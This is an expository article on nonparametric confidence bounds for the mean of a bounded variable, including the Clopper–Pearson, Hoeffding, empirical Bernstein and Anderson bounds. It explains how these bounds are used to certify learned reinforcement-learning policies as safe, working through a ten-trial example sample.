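# Confidence bounds for the mean of a bounded random variable and the safety certification of learned policies

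## What a certificate of safety asks of a confidence bound

A confidence bound for a mean is a number, computed from a sample, that lies on one side of the true average except with a small stated probability. When a random variable has a known range, such as a success rate or a score between 0 and 1, statisticians can construct these bounds without assuming any shape for its distribution. The oldest one still in wide use dates from 1934. Over roughly the last decade, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, have used these bounds to decide whether a learned policy is safe enough to deploy. A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on what a system observes. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can work out its behaviour from its parameters, so the practical way to judge it is to run it and score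 the results.

Suppose an engineer runs a policy n times and scores each trial between 0 and 1. The score of a trial is its return. The engineer may deploy the policy only if its mean return μ, the average over all the trials it might ever face, reaches a threshold fixed before testing, say 0.8. Ten trials give these returns:

0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99

We call these ten numbers the example sample. Their average is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but ten further trials of the same policy would have a different average, perhaps 0.76. The engineer needs to know how far below 0.84 the true mean could plausibly be.

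*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of the problem. A telecommunications operator buys a policy that controls part of its radio network. The vendor supplies the policy as a sealed program or a remote service to protect its intellectual property. The operator can send the policy observations, receive actions and count failures, and must accept or reject it on that evidence alone.

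### The certification rule and its two errors

The rule is to compute a lower confidence bound L from the n returns and to certify the policy only if L reaches the threshold. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, define the bound relative to a set of distributions. L is a valid lower confidence bound at error level α if, for every distribution F in the set,

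P_F( L(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ μ ) ≥ 1 − α,

where X₁ to Xₙ are independent returns from F and μ is the mean of F. With α = 0.05 the confidence level is 95%.

The most important part of the requirement is that the bound hold for every distribution. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) reserves the term "guaranteed coverage" for bounds that satisfy the inequality at every sample size, every error level and every distribution in the set. Student's t interval, the usual textbook method, does not have guaranteed coverage. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) expresses the same requirement as a worst case, defining a procedure's coverage level as the lowest probability of a correct statement over all distributions in the set. A worst case suits a safety decision because the engineer does not know which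 distribution the returns follow, and a rare failure of the policy may make it one for which coverage is poor.

An engineer who follows the rule can certify an unsafe policy or reject a safe one. If μ lies below the threshold, certification requires L to reach the threshold and therefore exceed μ, which happens with probability at most α when the bound is valid. But α does not limit the probability of rejecting a safe policy. For example, a bound that equals 0 on every sample has perfect coverage but never certifies anything. Rejecting safe policies less often requires a tighter bound or more trials, and much of the research on confidence bounds aims to make them tighter without losing coverage.

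GS and colleagues distinguish the confidence level, 1 − α, which deals with the uncertainty of a finite sample, from the threshold, which expresses how much risk the deployer will tolerate. In one test, they ran a policy for a simulated car through 10,000 episodes and counted an episode as a failure if the car missed its goal or used up its safety budget. The policy failed in 4.60% of episodes, against a limit of 5%, but they refused it because their upper bound on the true failure rate was 5.10%. They wanted 90% confidence across nine noise settings at once, so they divided α = 0.10 by nine, which raised the bound. With α = 0.10 for a single setting, the same record gives a bound of about 4.9%, and the policy passes under the same limit.

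In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) explained that, over many samples, the statement "the true proportion lies within these limits" is correct in the specified percentage of cases. The error level α therefore limits the share of unsafe policies that are certified. The share of certified policies that are unsafe can be much higher than α, because it also depends on which policies developers submit. If they submit a thousand unsafe policies and no safe ones, a 95% rule certifies up to about fifty, all of them unsafe.

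### From a test to a bound

Most valid bounds come from hypothesis tests. For a candidate value m, the hypothesis is that the true mean is m or less. A p-value for this hypothesis is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the sample, that has probability at most α of being α or less when the hypothesis is true, for every α. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) uses this definition, again with the worst case over all distributions that satisfy the hypothesis. The test rejects m when the p-value is α or less. A small p-value therefore means that a policy whose mean is m or less would rarely produce returns this high.

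To turn the test into a lower confidence bound, the engineer applies it to every candidate mean and takes the smallest candidate that is not rejected (strictly, the greatest lower bound of the candidates not rejected). The true mean μ is one of the candidates, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever μ is not rejected, the bound cannot exceed μ, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α.

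This step, called test inversion, lets a statistician work on one convenient hypothesis. Zhu and Duchi study only whether a non-negative random variable has mean at most 1. To test any other positive candidate m, a statistician first divides every observation by m. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) likewise inverts one-sided tests for non-negative variables into an interval for the mean of a variable on [0, 1].

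A method for computing lower bounds on the mean also gives upper bounds. If X lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − X, and its mean is 1 − μ. A lower bound of 0.95 on the mean of 1 − X is therefore an upper bound of 0.05 on the mean of X. Likewise, an upper bound on a failure rate, like the one for the simulated car, gives a lower bound on the success rate.

### Why the returns need a limited range

No useful confidence bound can achieve coverage for every distribution without some limit on the range. Suppose returns have no smallest value and a policy averages 0.84. A second policy behaves identically except that, once in a million trials, it scores −1,000,000. Its mean is about −0.16. In a thousand trials, this score appears with a probability of only about 0.1%, so the engineer almost always sees the same data from both policies. A valid 95% lower bound must be at or below −0.16 in at least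 95% of samples from the second policy, and therefore in at least 94.9% of samples from the first. Rarer and larger losses would push the bound down without limit.

Bahadur and Savage proved the general result in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof for confidence intervals when the variable has no limit in either direction. For any distribution P and any number y, we can mix into P a probability ε of one extreme value, placed so far out that the mixture has mean exactly y. A sample of n draws from the mixture contains no extreme value with probability at least 1 − nε, in which case it is distributed like a sample from P. A valid interval contains y with probability at least 1 − α under the mixture, and hence with probability at least 1 − α − nε under P. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the interval must contain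 y with probability at least 1 − α under P. This holds for every y, so the interval has infinite expected length.

Zhu and Duchi state that, as a consequence, a valid one-sided test of the mean has power at most α against every alternative. Power is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, so such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the corollary from the 1956 paper that bears most directly on certification: if a procedure is certain to give a finite lower limit under even one distribution, its worst-case coverage is zero. The theorem holds even if the experimenter decides after each observation whether to continue. Romano and Wolf note that it also holds when every moment of the distribution is finite, so assuming a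 finite variance does not avoid the result.

A known minimum return is enough for a useful lower bound on the mean. If no return can fall below 0, mixing any outcome with probability ε into a distribution with mean μ leaves a mean of at least (1 − ε)μ, so a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome lowers a mean of 0.84 by less than a millionth. Zhu and Duchi therefore assume only that observations are non-negative. The largest possible return need not be known, because a rare large return that the sample misses only raises the true mean further above the bound. An upper bound requires a known maximum instead.

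Returns rescaled to [0, 1] have a lower and an upper limit, and a bound that uses both can be tighter than one that uses only one. The engineer does not need to know the exact range to use the bounds that Phan and colleagues construct. Any interval that contains all possible returns preserves coverage, though an unnecessarily wide one can loosen the bound.

### Pass or fail: the Clopper–Pearson bound

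The simplest bounded return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its mean is the success rate, and the number of successes k in n independent trials follows the binomial distribution whatever the policy does inside a trial. The p-value for a candidate rate p is the probability that a policy with that rate would succeed at least k times. Inverting this test gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the rate at which that probability equals α. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the bound as the α-quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), which statistical software can compute, and sets it to 0 when there are no successes.

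If all n trials succeed, the formula becomes simple enough for a pocket calculator. A policy with success rate p produces n successes in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives the lower bound

L = α^(1/n).

To certify a success rate r, n must therefore be at least ln α / ln r. Rounding up to whole trials gives these minimum counts, all without a single failure:

| Required success rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
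|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate takes about ten times as many. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is close to 3/n. By this rule, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take three billion clean runs. For small samples, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, gives an upper bound of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Twenty successes in 20 trials therefore certify a success rate of at least 86.1%. The survey also gives a lower bound of 83.2% for the same record, from a two-sided interval that splits the error probability α between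 its two ends. Certification needs only the lower end, so a one-sided bound can assign all of α to it.

The more often a policy fails during testing, the more trials it needs to be certified. At 90% confidence and a permitted failure rate of 5%, GS and colleagues calculate that certification takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and most of the trials are needed to distinguish that rate from 5%.

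Planning for some failures can still be the better choice. If a policy's true failure rate is 1%, well inside the limit, an engineer who plans 45 trials and allows no failures will refuse it 36% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁵ is about 0.64. An engineer who plans 306 trials and allows up to ten failures will refuse it less than once in a thousand times, at the same α. Clopper and Pearson had this kind of planning in mind when they published charts for choosing a sample size in 1934.

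The bound is exact, meaning that its coverage never falls below 1 − α, and according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) some regulators insist on exact intervals for that reason. The bound is somewhat loose, however, because successes come in whole numbers, so the true error probability is usually below α. Independence between trials also matters. GS and colleagues ensure it by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode, which is harder to do with a physical robot.

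The returns in the example sample are not binary, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply directly to their mean. An engineer could still use it by deciding, before the trials, to count any return of at least 0.6 as a success. All ten trials then succeed, and the lower bound on the probability of success is 0.05^(1/10), or 0.741. Because every success is worth at least 0.6 and every failure at least 0, the mean return is at least 0.6 × 0.741 = 0.44, with 95% confidence. This bound is valid but loose for a sample that averages 0.84, because it treats a return of 0.99 as if it were 0.6.

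No valid method can give a bound above 0.741 on any sample of ten returns, provided its bound never falls when a return rises. Suppose a method gave a bound of 0.78 for ten returns of exactly 1, the best sample possible. A policy that scores 1 with probability 0.77 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.77, and it produces ten 1s with probability 0.77¹⁰, about 7%. The method would overstate that policy's mean more than 5% of the time, so it would not be valid. The same argument rules out every bound above 0.741. Ten trials therefore cannot certify a threshold of 0.8. For the example sample, a better method could raise the bound above 0.44 but not above 0.741.

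## Bounds from the sample mean and variance: Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein

Scoring each return as a pass or a failure gave the example sample a lower bound of 0.44. The simplest bound that uses the returns themselves takes their average and subtracts a margin. Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality behind it in 1963. For n independent returns between 0 and 1 with average X̄, the lower bound is

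L = X̄ − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

With ten returns and α = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/20) = 0.387, so the bound for the example sample is 0.84 − 0.387, or about 0.45.

### Deriving Hoeffding's bound

With a margin of ε, the bound is wrong when X̄ exceeds the true mean μ by more than ε, so the proof must show that this happens with probability at most α. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) builds the proof on Markov's inequality: P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c for any nonnegative variable Y and any c > 0. If Y reached c more often than that, those cases alone would raise its average above E[Y].

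Markov's inequality is of little use on the sample average itself, where it gives μ/(μ + ε), a number that does not shrink as n grows. The proof applies it to an exponential instead, because an exponential magnifies large deviations. For any λ > 0, X̄ − μ reaches ε exactly when e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) reaches e^(λnε), so

P( X̄ − μ ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[ e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) ].

The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent returns the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. The last factor is therefore E[e^(λ(X − μ))] raised to the power n. Seldin stresses that the proof needs independence at this step. For example, a simulator that restarts from the same random seed produces the same return every time, so the average of a thousand returns is no closer to μ than a single return.

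The engineer does not know E[e^(λ(X − μ))], but the range of the returns limits it. The exponential curve is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing X with a variable that has the same mean but takes only the values 0 and 1 can therefore only increase the expectation. For this two-valued variable, the logarithm of the expectation is

φ(λ) = ln(1 − μ + μe^λ) − λμ.

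φ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which is known as Hoeffding's lemma.

Putting the pieces together,

P( X̄ − μ ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)).

This inequality holds for every positive λ, and its right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting this value equal to α and solving for ε gives the margin √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). The best λ depends only on n and α, so the statistician can fix it before seeing any data, as the proof requires.

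Seldin illustrates Markov's inequality with the probability of getting at least eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.625, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.17. The exact probability is 0.055.

### Why the margin is so wide

The variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise is q(1 − q). Its maximum, 1/4, is also the largest variance that any variable on [0, 1] can have. Once 1/4 replaces q(1 − q), the margin no longer depends on the actual variance of the returns, so a policy that always scores between 0.83 and 0.85 gets the same margin as one that scores 0 or 1 at random. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note that the resulting interval, which they call arguably the most common of its kind, does not depend on the variability of the data. The sample variance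 of the ten example returns is s² = 0.0133, about a nineteenth of the maximum.

Keeping φ(λ) in the proof instead of replacing it with λ²/8 recovers a little of the loss. The result is called the kl bound, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it contains, and has to be computed by numerical search. For the example sample, it is 0.47. The gain is small because the proof still replaces the real returns with zeros and ones.

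Markov's inequality also contributes to the width. In a large sample of fair coin tosses, which have variance 1/4, the normal approximation gives a 95% margin of about 0.82/√n, while Hoeffding's is 1.22/√n. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them. For certification, though, Anderson's 1969 bound was already an alternative, and Phan and colleagues point out that it is never looser than Hoeffding's when α is at most 0.5.

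### Bringing in the variance

If the engineer knew the true variance σ², the proof could use it directly. Write Y for X − μ and expand e^(λY) in powers of Y. The first power averages to zero and the second to σ². Because Y never exceeds 1 in size, every higher power averages at most σ². Hence

E[ e^(λY) ] ≤ 1 + σ²(e^λ − 1 − λ),

and the remaining steps go through as before. The result is Bennett's inequality. As *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) explains, no closed formula turns it exactly into a confidence interval, so statisticians usually accept a slightly looser version:

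L = X̄ − √( 2σ² ln(1/α) / n ) − ln(1/α) / (3n).

The first margin term accounts for the ordinary scatter of the returns and shrinks with their standard deviation. The second, the range term, accounts for rare returns far from the mean. If σ² were known to be 0.0133, the lower bound for the example sample would be 0.65, compared with 0.45 from Hoeffding.

In practice the engineer has only the sample variance s², which can be too low by chance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this with a bound on the standard deviation itself. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

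σ ≤ s + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ).

Their proof bounds how much a single return can affect the sample variance s². Replacing one return lowers n·s² by at most 1, and the sum of the possible reductions over all n returns is small when s² is small. The sample standard deviation therefore rarely falls far below the true one.

Maurer and Pontil then spent half of α on this statement and half on Bennett's inequality, which changes ln(1/α) to ln(2/α) in both. Putting the upper limit for σ into Bennett's formula and rounding n down to n − 1 where convenient gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

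L = X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/α) / n ) − 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 in the range term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about σ, so six-sevenths of the term comes from having to estimate the variance.

Ten trials are too few for the empirical Bernstein bound to be useful. At α = 0.05, the variance term for the example sample is only 0.10, but the range term is 0.96, so the lower bound is −0.22, even though no return can be below 0. The bound is this loose because ten trials give a poor upper limit on the standard deviation. That limit is 1.02, although no variable on [0, 1] can have a standard deviation above 0.5. Even ten returns of exactly 1 would give a lower bound of just 0.04.

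With more trials, the empirical Bernstein bound improves relative to Hoeffding's, because its range term shrinks like 1/n and Hoeffding's margin only like 1/√n. At α = 0.05, it cannot be tighter than Hoeffding's with fewer than 52 trials, even if all the returns are identical. If s² is above about 0.20, it cannot be tighter at any sample size, because the variance term alone is larger than Hoeffding's margin. Returns that record only success or failure have a variance this high when the success rate is between roughly 30% and 70%. With the variance of the example sample, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter at 92 trials. At 1,000 trials its margin is 0.019, about half of Hoeffding's 0.039.

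### Sharper versions

Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, call an empirical Bernstein bound sharp if its margin approaches that of the known-variance formula, constants included, as n grows. Maurer and Pontil's bound is not sharp because it splits α evenly between the variance estimate and the mean. At α = 0.05, its margin stays about 11% too wide however large the sample. Wang and Ramdas make it sharp by giving the variance estimate only α/n and leaving the rest for the mean.

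Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas had already found a sharp bound that needs no split, because it never estimates σ separately. It compares each return Xᵢ with a forecast X̂ᵢ computed from the earlier returns. With ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, an inequality due to Steven Howard and colleagues states that, for any λ from 0 up to but not including 1,

E[ exp( λ(X − μ) − ψ(λ)(X − X̂)² ) ] ≤ 1.

Multiplying these terms over all n returns and applying Markov's inequality once gives, for a constant λ, the lower bound

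L = X̄ − ( ln(1/α) + ψ(λ) Σ(Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² ) / (nλ).

The squared forecast errors take the place of the sample variance. Suppose the engineer fixes λ at 0.75 in advance and forecasts each return as the average of the earlier returns and an initial guess of 0.5, with the guess counted as half a return. The lower bound for the example sample, taken in the order listed, is then 0.42, which is still below Hoeffding's 0.45 but far better than −0.22. The full method also adjusts λ from one return to the next.

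Wang and Ramdas compared the three bounds on simulated returns drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The table gives each bound's 95% margin as a multiple of the known-variance margin.

| Trials | Maurer and Pontil | Uneven split of α | Waudby-Smith and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

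The uneven split makes the bound slightly worse at 1,000 trials and better at 10,000. The forecasting method gives the best bound at every sample size tested, and its advantage is largest when there are few trials.

The newest closed formula is for an engineer who wants a valid bound after every trial. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one per observation, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, obtain theirs by exchanging two quantities in Howard's inequality. They put the forecast error inside ψ and the free parameter, now called ξ, outside:

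E[ exp( ξ(X − μ) − ξ²ψ(|X − X̂|) ) ] ≤ 1, for ξ between −1 and 1.

The exponent is now quadratic in ξ, much as it was quadratic in λ in Hoeffding's proof. This lets them average over a bell-shaped spread of values of ξ, so they need not commit to one. After t observations the margin on either side of the plain sample average is

(2/t) · √( U(ℓ + ½ ln 2U) ),

where U is a constant plus the sum of the terms ψ(|Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ|), and ℓ depends mainly on α. The sequence also remains valid when the mean drifts during testing, in which case it bounds the average of the means so far. The closed-form sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas requires a constant mean.

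In Chugg and Ramdas's simulations, the new sequence is tighter than the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas sequence from roughly 500 to 1,000 observations onwards and looser before that. In theory the advantage grows without limit, but only at the rate of ln ln t, which is just 2.6 after a million observations. Even in the limit, the new margin is wider than that of a comparable sequence with known variance, by about 17% for uniform returns and 24% for a fair coin, though the gap nearly vanishes when the variance is low. The formula takes effect only once U is large enough, and at the recommended setting U is too small for the ten example returns. An engineer who fixes the number of trials in advance has no reason to use the new sequence, since a sequence needs wider margins to be correct at every step.

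### What a closed formula is good for

Chugg and Ramdas acknowledge that bounds found by numerical search are usually tighter than closed formulas, especially on small samples. A closed formula is still useful for planning. Hoeffding's margin is known before the first trial, so the engineer can solve for n. A margin of 0.04, the distance from 0.84 down to the threshold of 0.8, takes 937 trials. To plan with the empirical Bernstein formula, the engineer must first guess the variance.

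Formulas also make proofs easier because they show how each quantity affects the result. Dividing α among N policies, as GS and colleagues divided it among nine noise settings, changes ln(1/α) in Hoeffding's formula to ln(N/α). At α = 0.05, the margins for a thousand policies are therefore only 1.8 times as wide as the margin for one. Maurer and Pontil used the same reasoning to study a learning rule that penalises candidates whose losses vary widely. They described a case in which the rule's shortfall from the best candidate shrinks like 1/n, while choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss can do no better than 1/√n. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses their bound because it is tighter when the variance is low and does not require knowing the variance beforehand.

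The last advantage is speed, which matters when a program recomputes a bound after every trial or for thousands of candidate policies. Chugg and Ramdas also derived a slightly tighter version of their sequence that requires a numerical search at each step. They could not see a difference when they plotted the two versions on simulated coin tosses, and they recommend the closed formula once it takes effect. Wang and Ramdas list as an open problem whether any closed formula can match the best bounds found by search.

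## Anderson's bound: a band around the whole distribution

In 1969 the statistician Theodore Anderson published a bound that uses the individual returns instead of only their sample mean and variance. It works with the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), the probability that a return is at most x. The sample version, the empirical CDF F̂(x), is the fraction of observed returns that are at most x. In the example sample, four of the ten returns are at most 0.82, so F̂(0.82) = 0.4.

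With high probability, the empirical CDF is within a known distance of the true CDF at every x, so the true CDF lies inside a band around the empirical one. Anderson's lower bound on the true mean is the smallest mean of any distribution inside the band. It can be wrong only if the true CDF lies outside the band.

### How wide the band must be

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the inequality behind the first step in 1956. It limits the largest gap between the two curves:

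P( |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The original version had an unspecified constant in place of the 2. Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that 2 is enough and that no smaller constant works for every sample size.

A lower bound on the mean needs only the upper edge of the band, because a higher CDF puts more probability on low returns. The one-sided form of the inequality is

P( F(x) > F̂(x) + ε for some x ) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

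provided the right-hand side is at most 0.5. Setting it equal to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) for any α up to 0.5. As Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, point out, this limit on α hardly matters, since α is normally far smaller.

The width ε is the same as Hoeffding's margin. At any single x, F̂(x) is an average of n zeros and ones with mean F(x), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap at that point to ε with probability 1 − α. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same limit at all points simultaneously.

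The width also does not depend on the policy. If F is continuous, the numbers F(X₁), …, F(Xₙ) are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the largest gap between the curves has the same distribution for every continuous F. When returns take only certain values, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, the gap tends to be smaller and the band is wider than necessary but still valid.

### From the band to the mean

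For returns between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area above the CDF:

μ = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(x)) dx.

To see why, we can draw each return as a strip from 0 to its value, so a return of 0.7 covers the line from 0 to 0.7. The fraction of strips that extend past x is 1 − F(x), and adding up these fractions along the line gives the average strip length, which is the mean return.

The candidate with the smallest mean has the highest CDF that the band allows, which is F̂(x) + ε, capped at 1. Sort the returns as z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ and set z₀ = 0. Between zᵢ₋₁ and zᵢ, the empirical CDF equals (i − 1)/n, so the area above the capped curve is a sum of rectangles:

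L = Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁) · max( 0, 1 − (i − 1)/n − ε ).

This is Anderson's lower bound. With ten returns and α = 0.05, ε is 0.387, and the example sample gives these rectangles:

| Range of x | Length | Fraction of returns above | Height after subtracting ε | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.613 | 0.3800 |
| 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.513 | 0.0462 |
| 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.413 | 0.0289 |
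| 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.313 | 0.0063 |
| 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.213 | 0.0085 |
| 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.0034 |
| 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.013 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.3 or less | 0 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.474, compared with 0.453 from Hoeffding.

The worst candidate moves the top 38.7% of the sample's probability to 0, the lowest possible return. The six lowest returns keep their full weight of one tenth each, and 0.90 keeps a weight of 0.013. The three highest returns, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, lose all their weight, so the bound would still be 0.474 if all three had been 1.

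The engineer can tighten the bound without lowering the guaranteed coverage by replacing ε with the exact width for the given n. Phan and colleagues find this width by simulation. They draw a million samples of n uniform random numbers, record the largest one-sided gap in each, and take the 95th percentile of those gaps. For ten returns, the exact width is 0.369, and the bound for the example sample rises to 0.490.

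### Why it is never looser than Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's bound subtracts ε from the sample mean, which is how much the mean would fall if a share ε of the probability moved from a return of 1 to a return of 0. Anderson's bound moves the same share to 0, but from returns that the policy actually achieved. None of these exceeds 1, so the mean falls by at most ε.

Learned-Miller and Thomas prove this algebraically for upper bounds, and their proof carries over to lower bounds when each return X becomes 1 − X. Dropping the "max" from Anderson's formula can only lower the result, because it lets some rectangles become negative. The remaining sum simplifies:

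L ≥ Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁)(1 − (i − 1)/n − ε) = X̄ − ε·zₙ ≥ X̄ − ε.

The last expression is Hoeffding's bound. The middle one improves on it by multiplying the margin by the largest observed return, zₙ. For the example sample, the three values from left to right are 0.474, 0.457 and 0.453.

Learned-Miller and Thomas state that Anderson's bound is strictly tighter than Hoeffding's whenever α is at most 0.5. That is slightly too strong for the width ε used here, because ten returns of exactly 1 give 0.613 under both bounds. Phan and colleagues show that, with the exact width, Anderson's bound is strictly tighter for every sample of at least three returns.

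Anderson's bound improves on Hoeffding's most when the returns are low. If no observed return exceeds 0.3, Anderson's margin is at most 30% of Hoeffding's. For a good policy, whose best returns are close to 1, the advantage shrinks as the sample grows, because the share ε gets smaller and soon comes entirely from returns near 1. Suppose 1,000 trials produced a hundred copies of the example sample. Anderson's margin would be 0.038 and Hoeffding's 0.039, while the empirical Bernstein margin would be about half as wide. A margin of 0.04 is enough to certify this policy at a threshold of 0.8, and reaching it would take about 920 trials with Anderson's bound and 937 with Hoeffding's.

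Hoeffding's inequality, however, needs only independent returns, while Anderson's bound also needs every return to come from the same distribution. Suppose an engineer tests a delivery robot in 500 trials by day and 500 by night. The two sets of returns probably have different distributions, so Anderson's guarantee does not apply, but Hoeffding's bound still holds for the average of the day and night means. The engineer can satisfy Anderson's assumption by choosing day or night at random before each trial, so that every return comes from the same mixture. Updating the policy halfway through the test also breaks the assumption, and randomising the conditions does not fix that.

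### Why the largest possible return does not matter

Anderson's formula does not include the largest possible return. The number 1 appears in it only as a total probability. Above the largest observed return, the empirical CDF is already 1, so the upper edge of the band is also 1 and the area above it is zero. The worst candidate puts no probability on returns higher than those in the sample, since doing so would raise its mean.

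If the scoring system in the example allowed scores up to 10, Hoeffding's margin would grow tenfold to 3.87, and its lower bound would be about −3. Anderson's lower bound would remain 0.474 because it doesn't depend on the maximum possible score. Phan and colleagues even compute it for Poisson counts, which have no upper limit. This is especially useful when the data come from a different policy, because reweighting the returns can make their largest possible value enormous.

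The bound depends heavily on the smallest possible return, because the worst candidate puts a share ε of its probability there. If the engineer could prove that no return falls below 0.5, that share would sit at 0.5 instead of 0, and the bound for the example sample would rise from 0.474 to 0.667. A guaranteed minimum return, such as one enforced by a controller that always stops the robot before a collision, can therefore improve the bound more than many further trials.

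### What a band of equal width wastes

The band has the same width everywhere, but the empirical CDF is much more accurate at the ends of the distribution than in the middle. The variance of F̂(x) is F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, which is largest where F(x) is one half and approaches zero in both tails. *Regularized Goodness-of-Fit Statistics and Exact Nonparametric Confidence Bands for Distributions* (Diouf and Dufour, 2026) therefore describes the equal-width band as quite uninformative in the tails.

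For a lower bound on the mean, error in the lower tail matters most. Suppose 1,000 trials produce no return below 0.5. If the engineer had chosen the 0.5 cutoff in advance, the Clopper–Pearson method would limit the probability of such a return to 0.3%. The equal-width band allows 3.9%, thirteen times as much, and Anderson's worst candidate assigns all of that probability to returns of 0.

Anderson's bound is also loose because the worst candidate follows the upper edge of the band along its whole length, whereas the empirical CDF of a misleading sample usually strays far from the true CDF over only part of the range. The true mean is therefore likely to be above the bound even if the true CDF leaves the band somewhere. Romano and Wolf saw this effect in simulations with samples of 10 and 30 from five distributions. The estimated coverage of Anderson's two-sided interval was 100% in every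 case, although the nominal level was only 90% or 95%.

Romano and Wolf also measured how much more data Anderson's interval needs. For large samples with returns uniform on [0, 1], the 95% interval extends 1.36/√n on each side of the sample mean. The best attainable figure is 0.57/√n, which the normal approximation gives when the variance is known. Anderson's interval is therefore 2.4 times as wide as the best attainable one, and it needs about 5.76 times as many trials to reach the same precision.

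### Bands of other shapes

Anderson's argument works with any valid band, so researchers have looked for bands that are narrower where the empirical CDF is more accurate. Learned-Miller and Thomas mention two such bands, by Diouf and Dufour (2005) and by Learned-Miller and DeStefano (2008). Romano and Wolf describe Gasko's (1991) one-sided method, which shapes the band to suit a distribution the statistician expects. In Gasko's simulations, the method improved somewhat on Anderson's bound.

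Diouf and Dufour's 2026 paper, which concerns bands for the CDF itself, explains the main design choice. A band can scale its width with the standard deviation of the empirical CDF:

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ c · √( F̂(x)(1 − F̂(x)) / n ).

Friedhelm Eicker proposed this scaling in 1979. An earlier version by Anderson and Donald Darling uses the true F in place of F̂ on the right-hand side. Both bands become narrower in the tails, but the multiplier c has to be large enough to keep the overall error probability at α, which makes them wider in the centre.

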